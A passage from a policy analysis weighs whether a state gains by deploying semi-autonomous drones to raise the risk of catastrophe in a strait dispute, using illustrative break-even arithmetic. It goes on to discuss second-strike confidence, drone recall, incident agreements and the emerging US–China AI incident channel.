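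The calculation below illustrates how much danger A can accept for a better chance of winning. It does not come from the literature.

Let V be what the strait is worth to A, and L what A would lose in a catastrophe. Let q be the amount by which the manufactured risk raises the chance that B concedes (in the earlier formula for automated threats, q meant something else). On average, the drones gain A qV. They also add to the chance of catastrophe, averaged over everything B might do, and A loses L if one happens. A breaks even when

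added chance of catastrophe = qV/L

The survey of British MPs suggests that q is roughly 0.09, since the MPs were about nine percentage points less willing to defy the automated threat than the human-controlled one. If V is 1 and L is 20, the drones leave A worse off once the added risk exceeds 0.45 percent, or about 1 in 220.

| Rise in the chance that B concedes (q) | Break-even risk if L is 5 | If L is 20 | If L is 100 |
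|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.4 percent | 0.1 percent | 0.02 percent |
| 9 points | 1.8 percent | 0.45 percent | 0.09 percent |
| 30 points | 6 percent | 1.5 percent | 0.3 percent |
| 60 points | 12 percent | 3 percent | 0.6 percent |

The nine points are a weak basis for a policy. They come from a small sample answering questions about an explicit nuclear threat, and a change in opinion need not change what a government does. A's threat is vaguer and involves mostly conventional weapons, so it might persuade fewer people, but it might persuade more because B's ships would face real drones.

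The added risk has several parts:

- A's own forces may start a catastrophe while B holds firm, or after B concedes but before A can recall them.
- B's disabling attack may start one.
- Forces to which B has delegated authority may start one.
- People on either side may take a false alarm or a minor clash for a major attack because they had no time to check.

Suppose B's responses and their risks are as follows. The risks for holding firm and for the disabling attack are the ones used earlier, and the rest are invented.

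| B's response | How often B chooses it | Chance of catastrophe | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concede | 40 percent | 0.5 percent | 0.20 points |
| Hold firm | 30 percent | 10 percent | 3.00 points |
| Disable the drones | 20 percent | 3 percent | 0.60 points |
| Hold firm and pre-delegate | 10 percent | 14.5 percent | 1.45 points |

The total risk is 5.25 percent, before any allowance for haste. If the same dispute without the drones would have carried a 1 percent risk, the drones have added 4.25 points. A would need q to be 85 points to break even, but B concedes only 40 percent of the time, so q can't be more than 40 points. A is therefore worse off on average, even if B would never have conceded without the drones.

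Making the drones less dangerous doesn't easily solve this. With these stakes, B has no reason to concede unless holding firm carries a risk above about 4.8 percent. If the risk is just above that level and q is nine points, A reaches the 0.45 percent risk it can accept when B holds firm in about one crisis in ten, even if every other response is safe. A larger L hardly changes that share, because it lowers both the risk A can accept and the risk needed to make B concede.

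### A state with more at stake

The calculation changes greatly if A cares much more about the strait than B does. Let V be 5 for A and 1 for B, with L still 20 for both. A can now accept an added risk of 2.25 percent when q is nine points, while B still becomes frightened at about 4.8 percent. If the other responses were safe, A could accept B holding firm in almost half of all crises. A government defending what it regards as its own territory might have stakes like these.

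Desperation has a similar effect. Suppose A would lose 20 in a catastrophe but will lose 15 of that anyway because it is losing a war. A catastrophe would then take only 5 more, so with V at 1, A's break-even risk is 1.8 percent. If the strait is also worth 5 to A, perhaps because the regime would fall without it, the break-even risk rises to 9 percent. A leader in that position can rationally accept the danger while understanding the odds. Horowitz suggests that Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons could follow from a belief that its conventional forces are weaker than America's.

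B's caution may help A as well. If B has no good way to disable the drones, it may hold back out of fear, as many Gray Region players with a vulnerable command system and no exploit said they did. A could also keep the crisis short. If B gave way within three days and the drones then stood down, both sides would have faced a total risk of only about 1 percent, at the daily risk of about 0.35 percent used earlier.

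This is the best argument for a threat like A's, and it may be correct for a few governments. But it requires A to know that its stakes are higher than B's, and in a territorial dispute both governments usually believe their own stakes are higher.

### When the rival's response cancels the gain

A also has to account for B's attempts to protect itself by attacking the drones. Most Gray Region teams with a cyber exploit used it once they had been invaded, but far fewer disabling attacks would make A's strategy a net loss. If B attacked the drones in only ten crises out of a hundred, and each attack had a 5 percent chance of starting a catastrophe, the average risk of catastrophe would rise by 0.5 percentage points. That increase would outweigh the deterrent gain when q is nine points, V is 1 and L is 20.

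A successful attack on A's drones is no better for A, which would lose them and get nothing from B. More frightening drones may only give B a stronger reason to find them and prepare access to them before the next crisis.

A loses decision time too, because when B delegates authority to its captains, A's leaders have less time to explain a malfunction before a captain shoots back. They may respond by giving their own machines looser orders, which leaves B with even less time. As in Schelling's account of surprise attack, both governments could act sensibly on what they know and still end up with more false alarms and less time to check them.

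The argument is weakest when B has no reliable way to attack and thinks that any attempt could start a nuclear war. The Gray Region teams had an unusually powerful cyber weapon, and few real governments can be as sure that theirs would work. Against a rival that can only hold firm or give way, A would still have to worry about its own machines, but not about provoking a disabling attack.

### Confidence in retaliation

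Horowitz expects the outcome to depend above all on second-strike capability. He argues that the more confident nuclear states are that they could retaliate after a first strike, the less likely they are to use AI in ways that raise the risk of escalation at machine speed. A government with that confidence can treat an alarm as probably false and wait, so the ten-minute limit matters much less to it.

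In the illustration, a secure B that held firm without pre-delegating would reduce the total risk by 0.45 points, which happens to equal the most risk A can accept when q is nine points. Most of the risk would remain because it comes from A's drones, which could still sink a ship by mistake even if B's arsenal were secure against a deliberate attempt to disarm it. B's confidence might also make it less willing to concede.

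AI may erode that confidence. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that by the mid-2030s AI-assisted research could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to about a tenth. A country with a lead in AI might then build enough hardware quickly enough to make a disarming strike realistic.

Horowitz doubts that this will be easy. To destroy mobile missile launchers, an attacker would have to track all of them at once across a large country, pass their positions to its weapons and hit them before they moved. Submarines are even harder, because small underwater drones have limited power and communicate poorly. He adds that nuclear war plans already allow for rapid conventional defeat, so losing a battle quickly need not leave a government unable to retaliate. But he accepts that the danger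 would grow if AI and related technologies advanced faster than most experts assume.

His thesis probably predicts who would build forces like A's better than it predicts whether those forces would work. The states least sure of their second strike are the most tempted by automation, and they also have the most to fear if a rival responds by attacking early. A secure B makes the crisis safer, but A must be secure too, or its leaders may panic instead. On the numbers used here, the drones do A more harm than good unless A has much more at stake than B, B cannot easily disable them, and A can call them off quickly.

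### Recall and incident agreements

Quick recall matters because the danger continues after B concedes. If the drones take ten days to stand down, and each day carries a risk of about 0.35 percent, B faces a risk of about 3.5 percent after conceding. If they stand down within an hour, the risk is around 0.015 percent. A recall order that works through jamming, or a timer like the one Leys proposed, would make conceding more attractive to B. Either would also let A back down, which the drones were supposed to prevent. A's best compromise may be to show B that it can recall the drones while giving B reason to believe that it won't do so until the ships leave.

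Governments could also agree in advance on how to handle accidents. Horowitz proposes an autonomous incidents agreement, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. Under that agreement, the two navies notified each other of certain activities and shared information, which he says mildly reduced the risk of accidental conflict. Under his version, states would share information about AI-enabled systems they had deployed.

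He expects such an agreement to work best in peacetime. Outsiders can't see how much autonomy a weapon has, and it is hard to convince a rival that a software fault really was a fault. States may also refuse to share details that would reveal a weakness or help the other side improve its own systems. A would have a further reason to refuse, since a rival that understood the drones would fear them less and be better able to disable them.

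### The US–China channel

The United States and China have agreed to set up an AI dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, which could become a small part of such an arrangement. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced both after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirmed them. The two governments had met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. Earlier in September 2026, they also held a separate AI dialogue, the first within their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' texts on the new agreement, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses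 Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence".

The channel was still unfinished in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were setting up a direct link so that each could promptly warn the other of serious incidents (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). Before the Shenzhen summit, Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* still listed the link among the aims of the talks. As of December 2026, these November accounts were the latest public reports on its progress, and they did not explain who would answer a call or whether a military accident would count as an incident.

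The summit did not settle such details. When asked what minimal safeguards on AI would mean, Trump said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz (*Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*). Bessent later described an understanding on human involvement in military decisions, but VOA reports that no written statement from the talks mentions it.

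A working channel could still help in a crisis like the one in the strait. It would be too slow to stop a drone 20 seconds from a ship. But after the ship had sunk, A's leaders could tell B within minutes that they had not ordered the attack and were recalling the other drones. B would have some reason to believe that A had not ordered the attack, because A had already said publicly that it did not fully control its forces. B would need to see the other drones leave to believe that A was recalling them.
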